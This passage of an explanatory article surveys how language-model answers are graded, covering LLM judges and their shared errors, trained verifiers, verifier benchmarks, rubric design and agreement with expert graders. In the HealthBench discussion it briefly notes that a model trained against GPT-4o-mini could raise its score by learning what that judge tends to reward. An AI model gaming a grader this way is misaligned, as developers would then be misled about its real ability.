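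A longer prompt can make a judge less accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with a short and a long alternative. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy was 99.6% with the basic prompt, 94.0% with the short one and 83.5% with the long one, where all its errors came from being too strict. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 96.8% with the basic prompt to 97.2% with the long one. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore work badly with another, and the only way to find out is to test the judge and prompt together on responses that people have graded.

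### Mistakes that judges share

A judge may make the same mistake as the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what happens when a judge's own answers replace the reference answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

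A good reference removes most of this problem because the judge no longer has to supply the answer. The answer-matching study found no sign that its judges favoured their own responses. The problem can return when the reference doesn't fully settle whether a response is correct, for example when the response adds a claim the reference doesn't mention.

Developers often use several judges and take a majority vote. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Voting helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to fail on the same items. If k judges are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of c, they carry about as much information as

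k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

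A gap in the reference can mislead every judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges who had only the references gave low scores to correct answers that the references omitted. Averaging several judges cannot remove an error they share. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found some of these gaps because many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers.

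Disagreement between judges is still useful for choosing which responses a person should check. On Yeadon and colleagues' school and textbook questions, the 20% of responses on which the judges disagreed most accounted for 59% of the committee's total error when the committee graded without a solution. This worked less well on the exam questions and not at all on the essays. It also can't catch mistakes that all the judges make, such as the zeros that all five gave to 12 correct responses.

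### New versions of the judge

Companies regularly replace their models, and a new version may grade differently under the same prompt and isn't always a better judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested judges on student essays, agreement with human scores rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced version 4, then fell by more when 4.6 replaced 4.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of a set of proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable improvement between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

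All three studies asked the judge for a score or a preference without giving it a reference answer. Verdicts are probably more stable when the judge checks short answers against a reference. When the answer-matching study switched between DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as judges, none of the changes in the ranking of the evaluated models was statistically significant. A new version of the judge could have a larger effect with long references, which leave more room for interpretation.

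Developers can avoid unannounced changes to a judge model by using an open model and keeping a copy of it. If they have to change judges, they can run the old and new ones on the same hand-graded responses and compare their error rates. Scores from before and after the change are comparable only if those rates are similar or the developers correct for the difference.

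## What do models trained as verifiers add?

A trained verifier is a language model, usually much smaller than the large commercial ones, that developers fine-tune only to compare responses with references. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of them in *xVerify*. The smallest was almost as accurate as GPT-4o, with only half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough to run on a laptop. Grading the paper's 6,122 test answers with GPT-4o cost $13.09. At that rate, grading for a training run that needs a million verdicts would cost about $2,100.

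### How developers make one

For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions from 24 datasets. They kept about 37,000 of the responses for training.

GPT-4o then labeled each response twice by comparing it with its reference, using a different prompt each time. People checked the labels for the harder mathematics problems and for every case where the two labels disagreed, and they checked all the labels in the test data.

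The team then added harder examples. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each mathematical reference in three to five equivalent forms. They also renumbered the options in multiple-choice questions and reworded the sentence that announces the answer, using more than 1,000 patterns. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples. The team fine-tuned 14 open models on it to predict the right label from a question, a response and a reference.

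Other teams follow the same steps but choose their examples differently. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained on 14,000 examples, most of them labelled by models, and dropped those on which the models strongly disagreed. That removes many wrong labels but probably also some of the most useful examples. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, kept the disputed examples instead. Three models each gave three verdicts on each of 1.14 million responses, and the team kept only the roughly 63,000 on which the nine verdicts were not unanimous. OpenAI's o3 gave the final verdict on the most disputed ones.

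A verifier also needs training on wrong answers that resemble the reference, or it may learn to accept any similar answer. Feng and colleagues had o3 write new cases modelled on ones that were hard for their verifier, then kept those the verifier got wrong. They repeated this four times to get 9,456 examples.

Some of SCI-Verifier's near misses seem to be accidental. Zheng and colleagues prompted models to list equivalent forms of an answer, but some of the examples in the prompts are not equivalent. The examples for ethanol include "EtOH", which is equivalent, and "polar protic solvent", which also describes water. The examples for the interval from 0 to 1 include a set of only five numbers. The team relied on models and experts to label such cases correctly afterwards.

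### Direct verdicts, reasoning and tools

xVerify gives its verdict immediately, in a single word. SCI-Verifier writes a short analysis first, averaging about 490 tokens on its own benchmark. Zheng and colleagues taught it to do so by fine-tuning it on brief explanations from larger models, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and penalised long outputs. When they trained on the same data without the reasoning, accuracy fell substantially.

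CoSineVerifier can also call a Python interpreter or a unit converter. During reinforcement learning, it earned 1 point for a correct verdict, plus half a point if it had used a tool, and lost half a point for a wrong verdict reached without one. This training raised the accuracy of its tool-assisted verdicts from 76.9% to 90.0%.

One of Feng and colleagues' examples, a question about the energy of a molecule's lowest empty electron orbital, shows what the converter is for. The reference answer is 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole, and the response is −7.00 kilojoules per mole.

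A direct verifier like xVerify would receive these texts and return "Correct" or "Incorrect". It would probably reject the response, since neither the numbers nor the units match. But it might reject 8.78 kilojoules per mole for the same reason, even though that equals the reference value in other units. The one-word output doesn't show whether the model did the conversion.

CoSineVerifier used the converter to change 7.0 kilojoules per mole into 4.37 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. It rejected the response because this value is about 20% below the reference. It would presumably have accepted 8.78 kilojoules per mole. However, it left out the response's minus sign when it called the tool. This didn't affect the verdict here, but a response of −8.78 would have matched the reference exactly once the sign was dropped, and the verifier might have accepted an answer with the wrong sign.

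A tool also helps only if the verifier runs the right test. In another example, the task was to give an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape. CoSineVerifier used Python to compare the response with the reference letter by letter and rejected it because they differed. But many sequences can fold into the same shape, and Zheng and colleagues' prompts list such sequences as equivalent answers. The verifier should have checked how the proposed sequence folds.

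Matching "sodium chloride" with NaCl requires knowledge rather than calculation, so a direct verifier that has seen enough such pairs can do it. But a verifier that learns to treat names and formulas as interchangeable will sometimes be wrong, because some formulas, unlike NaCl, belong to more than one compound. Zheng and colleagues' prompts, for example, give C₂H₄O₂ as another form of acetic acid, but it is also the formula of methyl formate.

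### The final answer or the whole response

xVerify reads the whole response, so no program has to extract the final answer first, but the model then has to work out which of many intermediate results is the final one.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of input on the same questions. The 9-billion-parameter version of xVerify was right 89.07% of the time when given only the boxed answer and 90.96% when given the full response. The gain is small, perhaps because the model that wrote the responses was instructed to box its answers. It would presumably be larger for responses with no box.

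How much of the response the verifier sees matters more when the answer is an explanation. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) show their verifier only the last line of each response, where the prompt asks for a final answer. That works for a name or a number, but if the answer is a paragraph of causes and effects, the last line may contain only one of them.

### Yes or no, or a graded score

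Su and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number between 0 and 1. Their verifier is supposed to output either 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), and like any language model it assigns a probability to each possible output. The score is

score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the verifier gives 1 a probability of 0.72 and 0 a probability of 0.24, the score is 0.72/0.96 = 0.75.

A score of 0.75 reflects the verifier's confidence in accepting the response, not partial credit for the share of it that is right. If the reference gives three causes and the response gives two, the score might be near 0 because the verifier detected the omission with high confidence, or near 1 because it failed to detect it. A graded score is useful when a loosely worded reference makes the correct verdict uncertain, but it doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong.

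Su and colleagues trained a verifier with 7 billion parameters on labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size. They took 40,000 university exam questions, collected four responses to each while training another model, and had Qwen label all 160,000 responses. The verifier learned from these labelled responses, not from the dataset of 570,000 questions with expert-written answers that they also announced.

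The main test of the verifier was its use as a reward. A model trained on the verifier's graded scores got 31.2% on a multi-subject exam, compared with 27.3% for one trained on its yes-or-no verdicts and 24.2% for one trained on exact matching. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the exam and had also supplied the verifier's labels, so any mistakes it shares with the verifier would have raised the scores of the two models trained with the verifier.

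### Benchmarks for verifiers

Two teams independently released benchmarks called VerifyBench within about two months of each other. One of them, from Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), also has a harder version. Zheng and colleagues built SCI-VerifyBench alongside their verifier. Each item in these benchmarks consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a human label.

| Benchmark | Items | Subjects | Labelled by | Choice of responses |
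|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | 2,000 | General, logical and mathematical reasoning | At least two annotators, with another to settle disputes | One correct and one incorrect for each question |
| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | 1,000 | The same | The same | Five judge models split three to two |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 3,989 | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology | Two annotators and a reviewer, from a team of subject experts | All written by one model, QwQ-32B |
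| SCI-VerifyBench (Zheng and colleagues) | 2,500 | The same four, plus general questions | At least two people with a degree, with a third to settle disputes | Models disagreed on the label; 750 are rewritten answers |

On the ordinary version of Yan and colleagues' benchmark, general models scored higher than trained verifiers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 95.9% and Qwen3-32B 95.8%. Among the trained verifiers, Su and colleagues' model scored 94.0%, CompassVerifier-32B 92.6%, and xVerify-8B 92.0%. Math-Verify scored 67.0%.

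The hard version appears to reverse this for many models. Qwen3-32B fell to 71.8%, while xVerify-8B scored 83.1%. But the items were chosen based on disagreements among five judges, including Qwen3-32B, which put that model at a disadvantage. Its score is also only 0.9 points above the 70.9% a verifier would get by rejecting every answer.

The prompt matters too. Three teams ran some of the same models on VerifyBench-Hard, and their accuracy figures (in percent) differ in a revealing way:

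| Model | Type | Yan and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 54.7 | 85.2 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 70.9 | 84.4 | 83.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | General | 84.3 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| xVerify-8B | Trained | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained | 87.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |

The trained verifiers scored almost the same in all three studies, but Llama-3.3-70B's scores ranged over 30 points. Zheng and colleagues let the general models reason before answering and gave them detailed grading rules, which probably explains most of the difference. With those prompts, the general models in the table did slightly better than xVerify-8B.

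Much of the benefit of training here is that nobody has to find a good prompt. But verifiers normally run with the prompt they were trained on, and some are less accurate with a different one. When Zheng and colleagues gave CompassVerifier-7B a prompt adapted from xVerify's, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 80.3%, while SCI-Verifier-8B lost less than a point.

On SCI-VerifyBench, SCI-Verifier-8B scored 86.3%, GPT-5 84.9% and xVerify-8B 75.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of about one and a half points, so SCI-Verifier's lead over GPT-5 may be due to chance. SCI-Verifier also had an advantage because its training examples came from the same process as the test. In chemistry it scored 80.6%, well below GPT-5's 88.0%.

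GPT-5 did worst on the rewritten answers, scoring below 50% in mathematics and physics. It may be weak at recognising unusual forms. But the prompts that produced these answers also asked for approximations, such as replacing sin x with the first terms of its series. If the experts counted some of these as equivalent, GPT-5 may have lost points for rejecting them, while SCI-Verifier had learned from its training data to accept them.

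Feng and colleagues report 89.7% for CoSineVerifier on the same benchmark, but that doesn't show that it beats SCI-Verifier. They didn't test SCI-Verifier, and they measured much higher scores than Zheng and colleagues did for some other models, such as gpt-oss-20b (85.0% versus 70.3%).

Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are more accurate than general models, but the margin depends on which general model they are compared with. Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons before answering, had the highest accuracy on whole responses at 91.1%, while the best trained verifier reached 91.0%. Their overall scores are consistent with a test of only about 250 biology questions, not the roughly 1,000 per subject they describe, so the biology results are less certain than they look.

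### High accuracy and missed answers

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so two verifiers with similar accuracy can behave very differently. On Li and colleagues' mathematics questions, xVerify-8B had an accuracy of 81.58% and a recall of only 55.80%. The published percentages fit a set of 999 responses, of which 362 were correct, and from these totals we can work out the individual errors:

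| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct responses rejected (of 362) | Incorrect responses accepted (of 637) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 81.58% | 160 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general model | 78.18% | 29 | 189 |

xVerify-8B rejected nearly half of the correct responses. Its accuracy still looks good because most of the responses were wrong and it rejected almost all of those. A verifier that rejected everything would have scored 64%. Qwen2.5-7B was only three points less accurate but made the opposite mistake, accepting about three in ten of the wrong responses.

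Li and colleagues attribute the low recall to strictness, meaning that trained verifiers reject answers that match the reference only loosely. This strictness could come from training. A verifier learns which differences don't matter from the variants in its training data, but that data can't include every way of writing a formula, so the verifier may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form.

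The lack of reasoning is probably another cause. Showing that two formulas are equivalent may take several lines of algebra, and a direct verifier has no space to write them down. Qwen3-14B, which can write out its working, recognised 80% of the correct mathematics responses. In chemistry, where a variant is often just another name for the same substance, xVerify-8B had a recall of 96.5%.

An overall accuracy figure can hide low recall, so developers need to see a verifier's recall on their own subject.

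### Running a rule-based checker first

A developer doesn't have to choose between rules and a model. In a two-stage design, a rule-based checker grades every response and a model regrades only those it rejects. StudyBench works this way with a judge model, and the TinyV team trained a small verifier for the same purpose. A response passes if either stage accepts it, so if the rules have recall r₁ and false-positive rate f₁, and the model has r₂ and f₂ on the responses that reach it,

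combined recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁)·r₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁)·f₂

Suppose the rules accept 45% of correct science answers and 1% of incorrect ones, and the model accepts 80% of the remaining correct answers and 4% of the remaining incorrect ones. The combined recall is then 89%, and the false-positive rate is about 5%. The model's recall has to be measured on the responses the rules reject. Ordinary benchmarks also include the easy matches, so their recall figures will usually be too high.

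How many model calls the first-stage rules save depends on how often they accept a response. In the TinyV audit of mathematics, about a quarter of the responses would have needed the model. On StudyBench's olympiad questions, 89% still went to the model, so the rules saved little. When the references are paragraphs, the rules would accept almost nothing and could be left out.

The design also can't undo a wrong acceptance by the rules, such as those Math-Verify made on PrincipiaBench.

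Li and colleagues recommend a different pipeline, in which a general model filters the responses and a trained verifier then checks the ones that pass. Requiring both to accept a response reduces false positives, but the combined recall can't be higher than that of the stricter stage. With xVerify-8B as the second stage, recall would be at most 56% on their mathematics questions.

### Paragraph-length references

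Very little of this evidence concerns long reference answers. Chen and colleagues designed xVerify for questions with one definite answer, and their short-answer category contains answers like names and dates. Yan and colleagues removed open-ended questions and proofs. In SCI-VerifyBench, the average answer is 25 tokens (about 19 words). Li and colleagues' responses average 4,553 tokens, but they don't report how long the references are. Finding a short answer in a long response is a different problem from comparing two explanations.

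The longest references come from an earlier version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, in which Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) also used Chinese school mathematics. The references averaged 34 words for primary school, 36 for middle school and 54 for high school, and they often mixed the answer with its explanation or covered several sub-questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o agreed closely on these questions, with a kappa above 0.86. Both are general models, so their agreement doesn't show how well the trained verifier agrees with people. The 2026 version adds a human check of 500 responses, but again only for the two general models.

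The grading rules also work poorly for paragraph-length answers. SCI-Verifier's prompt, like the answer-matching prompt, treats a partial match as incorrect, so it would mark an answer to the archosaur question wrong even if the answer left out only buoyancy.

The training data contains few examples of the mistakes that matter most in long answers. Feng and colleagues sorted the verification errors in their disputed examples into 15 types. About 25% involved calculation, and only 0.7% involved a response that mixed correct content with unrelated, incorrect claims. A developer training a verifier for paragraphs would need to collect and label many more of these mixed responses.

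## How do rubrics grade a long answer?

A rubric is a list of separate criteria. The judge decides only whether the response meets each one, and a program combines those decisions into a score. A judge that gives a single verdict on a paragraph has to decide how much of the reference the response must contain, but with a rubric, the developer decides this in advance.

### A rubric with four criteria

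One LFQA-E question asks why the Yangtze estuary has so many sandbars. A geographer could turn its reference answer into this rubric:

| The response says that... | Weight |
|---|---|
| the river carries a lot of sediment | 5 |
| the sediment settles because the water slows down on the flat land | 5 |
| the tides increase the deposits by holding the river back | 3 |
| the estuary is where the river meets the sea | 1 |

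If w is a criterion's weight, and j is 1 when the response meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = Σ w·j / Σ w

where Σ means the sum over all the criteria. The weights here add up to 14. A response that misses only the tides scores (5 + 5 + 1)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. One that misses only the river's sediment scores 9/14, or 0.64. Word overlap gave the location more than twice as much credit as the sediment, while this rubric gives it a fifth as much.

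The judge still has to recognise each point when it is worded differently, but checking one claim at a time is closer to the short-answer grading that judge models do well. A response loses no marks for adding true material that the reference lacks. The developer can also see which points a model tends to miss.

### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

Each criterion should contain one claim. If a criterion requires both the slow water and the tides, and a response mentions only the tides, neither verdict is quite right. The simplest solution is to split the criterion in two. Another is to allow partial credit, and the formula still works if j can be a fraction. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research questions, grades each criterion from 0 to 4.

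A criterion should also be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without knowing the subject. "Explains the role of the tides correctly" isn't self-contained, because the judge has to know what that role is. The version in the table states the role. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a science benchmark from OpenAI, required its question writers to define every variable and give a specific condition for passing, such as writing a particular equation.

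The judge must be able to decide from the response alone whether it meets each criterion. "Shows real understanding" doesn't allow this, and neither does a criterion that only repeats the question, such as "explains why the estuary has so many sandbars". Yifei and colleagues catch some of the criteria that repeat the question with a program that checks whether each criterion contains at least one substantive word that isn't in the question.

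General criteria tend to fail the same tests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rubrics as the source of reward. One version used the same four criteria for every question, including that the response contains correct information without factual errors. This version did worse than training with rubrics written for each question, which is unsurprising, since a judge applying that criterion has to grade without a reference answer.

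### Experts and survey articles as sources

Subject experts are the obvious people to write rubrics. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Few developers can afford to pay experts for that much work, so others look for knowledge that experts have already written down.

Yifei and colleagues built their rubrics from survey articles, which summarise the research on a topic. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, read sections of these articles and write a question and a reference answer from each. The model then wrote one list of criteria from the question and reference answer and another from the question alone, and merged them, keeping about eight of the most important. About 61% of the final criteria came from the first list. The finished dataset has 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with 160,000 criteria.

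Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, checked samples from eight fields. They judged that 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in the answer. Criteria written without a survey did almost as well on this measure, but the annotators found 11% of them empty, unclear or mistaken. Some required the answer to cite papers that don't exist.

The annotators also chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with their choices 71% of the time when it compared the answers directly. Combining its direct preference with rubric scores raised this to 74%. The annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time, so the rubrics closed about a quarter of the gap. The test provides little evidence about most of the 75 fields, because about two-thirds of the annotators worked on language processing or computer vision, and none was a chemist.

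A survey also reflects its authors' choices. About 8% of the criteria require the response to cite a particular paper, and even the best system fully met only 11% of these. Some of the responses that failed may have supported the same claim with a different, equally good paper.

### Turning a reference answer into a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues gave a model questions and reference answers from existing datasets, and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The model had to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake or omission. It wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, averaging 7.5 criteria per rubric.

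One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount), but recommends about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The model turned this answer into seven criteria. The essential ones are using the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. The important ones are explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the calculation, and using the patient's data. The optional one is explaining what the deficit means, and the pitfall is leaving out the risks of overcorrection.

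The rubric uses the reference's choice of dose, so a response that followed the common rule of thumb of giving half the deficit first, which would be 390 mEq, would fail an essential criterion. If the reference's formula were wrong, the error would affect at least two criteria, the one for the formula and the one for the worked calculation. A correct response could still earn credit for the criteria that the error doesn't affect, whereas a single right-or-wrong comparison would give it nothing.

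When the reference is short, most of the rubric has to come from elsewhere. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the whole reference is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." Only one of the model's seven criteria comes from that sentence. The others come from the question or the model's own knowledge. One requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, a word the model copied from the question and presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers." Another requires the response to analyse the "inherent chemical properties" of the substances but doesn't specify which properties, so it isn't self-contained.

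To test the method, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different rewards and scored each version on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10.

| What the judge had when rating responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
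| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer did about as well as rubrics written by physicians. Model-written rubrics made without the reference did only slightly better than showing the judge the reference directly, although the paper describes that difference as significant. The best results therefore seem to need both a reference and separate criteria.

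HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so it favours rubric training. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in training and testing, so a model could have scored higher by learning what that judge tends to reward. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so it avoids both problems. There, rubric training beat training on ratings without a reference by about 7% in relative terms, and beat training on ratings with a reference by a small margin.

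### Penalties for errors

A rubric that lists only points to include rewards long responses. Yifei and colleagues normally ask for answers of about 250 words. When they removed this limit, the average answer from Perplexity's deep research system grew from 267 words to 1,431, and its score rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. The longer answers probably contained more useful information, but any false claims would have lowered the score only if they conflicted with a criterion.

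One remedy is to add criteria with negative weights. Suppose the sandbar rubric also has a weight of −4 for saying that dams upstream have increased the river's sediment, when dams actually trap it. A response that makes all four correct points and this mistake scores (14 − 4)/14, or 0.71. The denominator must include only the positive weights. Including the negative weight would reduce it to 10, so this response would get a perfect 1.0 and the same response without the mistake would get 1.4.

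A criterion's wording also has to match the sign of its weight. The pitfall in the boric acid rubric has a weight of −1 and is written as a rule that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds determines the acid's solubility. A judge that reads this literally will mark the pitfall as met when a response avoids the mistake, and the program will then subtract a point from a good response.

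For training with the formula, Gunjal and colleagues say they worded pitfalls positively, as mistakes the response avoids, and gave them a positive weight. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. But an empty response avoids most mistakes, so it would score 0.9/5.3, or 17%, on the boric acid rubric.

Penalties only work for mistakes that somebody predicted. Removing the pitfalls from the medical rubrics left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of whole research projects, adds general criteria to the rubric that experts wrote for each task. These cover problems such as hallucination and unsupported claims, so they can catch unexpected errors, but the judge needs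 to know some physics to apply them.

### Essential criteria

In a weighted sum, several minor successes can offset a serious failure. Under the instructions for writing the medical rubrics, a response is invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but the formula doesn't enforce this. A response that recommended 15 mEq of bicarbonate instead of 150 but met every other criterion would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

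Giving the dose criterion more weight helps only a little, because the other criteria still count. A stricter rule gives a zero or another failing score to any response that misses an essential criterion. Under this rule, the sandbar response that leaves out the river's sediment fails, while the one that leaves out the tides still scores 0.79.

The stricter rule makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect response then fails about 10% of the time if there are two essential criteria, and 23% of the time if there are five. A wrong reference also does more harm, since a single essential criterion based on it can make every correct response fail. It is therefore best to have few essential criteria and to have an expert check them first.

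The judge can also read the rubric and give one overall rating, which produced the best results overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. This lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying without a special rule, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria.

### FrontierScience

Wang, Lin and colleagues worked with 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, to write research questions for FrontierScience. Each question is a self-contained problem that a researcher might meet during a project and should take at least three to five hours to solve. At least two other experts reviewed each question and its rubric. The team published 60 of the more than 200 questions, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology.

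Every rubric is worth 10 points, which cover intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. GPT-5 reads the question, the rubric and the response, considers each criterion in turn, and returns the total. A response succeeds if it gets at least 7 points. The benchmark score is the percentage of responses that succeed, so a response below 7 gets no partial credit.

The judge has to follow the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong, so any errors in it affect the score. One chemistry question, for example, is about making a plastic that conducts electricity. In the last step, a weak base and an oxidising agent remove hydrogen from the plastic under mild conditions, although the base alone should be too weak to do this. The rubric gives one point for proposing that the two chemicals first form a charge-transfer complex, a loose pairing in which one partly gives an electron to the other. It gives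 another for explaining how this complex loosens the hydrogen. A response with a different but plausible mechanism would lose both points. Under the guidelines, criteria should be independent, but these two depend on the same hypothesis.

The team also discarded or rewrote questions on which OpenAI's models scored highly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this kind of filter can increase the share of faulty questions, though the expert reviews should have removed many of them. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage compared with others.

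In the first tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 shared the highest score, 25%. In August 2026, Apodex, which develops AI agents, reported 63.3% for a team of agents running its Apodex 1.1 model. A smaller version with 35 billion parameters scored 45.0% alone and 51.7% as a team (*Apodex 1.1*, 2026). Its predecessor had scored 25.0%.

These results don't show exactly how much the models themselves improved. OpenAI tested its models without web browsing, whereas Apodex blocked websites that host benchmark answers, which suggests that its agents could search the rest of the web. With only 60 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The difference between the smaller model's two scores could therefore be due to chance, but the rise from 25% to 63% is much too large for that.

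### Grading the derivation

FrontierScience gives points for intermediate steps partly because wrong reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. In an example from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the task is to find the area of a circle with a radius of 2, but the response uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The correct formula, πr², also gives 4π when the radius is 2. A verifier that compares only final answers accepts the response, but the same method would give the wrong area for almost any other circle.

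The cork calculation in the Durham study was a similar case. Wang, Guo and colleagues call such cases lucky guesses and built a benchmark to test whether verifiers detect them. They collected problems from university textbooks and exams and had a range of models solve them. GPT-OSS-120B then graded each solution eight times, and the team kept only the solutions on which its verdicts varied. Eighteen experts labelled about 2,530 of these, judging the final answer and the whole solution separately.

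The paper presents 16.98% as the general rate of lucky guesses in responses to science and engineering problems. But the published percentages fit 429 lucky guesses among 2,527 responses, a total almost exactly the size of the benchmark. The figure therefore probably describes solutions the team selected because they were hard to grade, and the rate among ordinary responses may be much lower.

Trained verifiers caught few of the lucky guesses. CompassVerifier caught 4.7%, SCI-Verifier 9.1% and xVerify 11.9%, as expected, since their developers trained them to compare final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, prompted to check the derivation too, caught 45.9%. That probably understates its usual ability, because the team had chosen the solutions on which it was inconsistent.

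Checking the derivation also helped in training. When GPT-OSS-120B rewarded only solutions with both a correct answer and a sound derivation, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when only the answer counted. But its score on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

A rubric can grade the derivation with separate criteria. For the circle, one criterion could require the answer 4π and another the formula πr². But a correct response that found the area by integration might never write that formula. Wang, Guo and colleagues' grading prompt avoids this problem by treating a derivation as correct unless it contains a fundamental error, such as a false fact, a miscalculation or a gap in the logic. Any valid method can then pass, but the judge has to find the errors itself, so the criterion is no longer self-contained.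 When every valid method must produce the same intermediate result, the rubric can avoid both problems by requiring that result.

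## How closely do rubric grades match expert judgement?

A rubric score can differ from an expert's opinion of an answer because the judge applies a criterion differently from the expert, for example by rejecting a correct paraphrase. Even if the judge applies every criterion as the expert would, the rubric may leave out something the expert cares about. Researchers can measure the first problem by having experts and judges grade the same criteria. The second is harder to measure because experts have to assess whole answers by their own standards.

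### Experts and judges on the same criteria

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models on long reports by three AI systems that search the web and write up what they find. The benchmark has 101 questions, on topics from machine learning to history and consumer advice, and people wrote all 2,593 grading criteria. Nine experts and three judge models graded 303 reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

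The team measured agreement with macro F1, taking the expert's verdicts as correct. They calculated an F1 score from precision and recall for each possible verdict, then took the plain average, so a rare verdict counted as much as a common one.

If an expert finds that a response meets 70 of 100 criteria and a judge marks all 100 as met, the judge is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A judge that guessed at random, but used each verdict as often as the expert, would have a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two possible verdicts and 0.33 with three.

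The judges in the study scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with all three levels.

### Yes or no, or several levels

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones, but their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The score expected from random guessing drops from 0.50 with two grades to 0.33 with three, so some of the fall in agreement comes from the measure itself. The yes-or-no figures also come from the same three-level verdicts, with "partially satisfied" recounted as "not satisfied", and merging two categories can remove disagreements but not create them. The comparison doesn't test whether the judges would do better if asked for a plain yes or no.

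Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in students' short science answers in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. They gave the open model Qwen 2.5-72B each question with a reference answer and grading guidelines. The model's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa to correct for chance, was 0.51 with two labels (correct and incorrect) and 0.34 with five. The five labels are categories such as "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant" rather than steps on a scale, so the result applies only loosely to partial credit.

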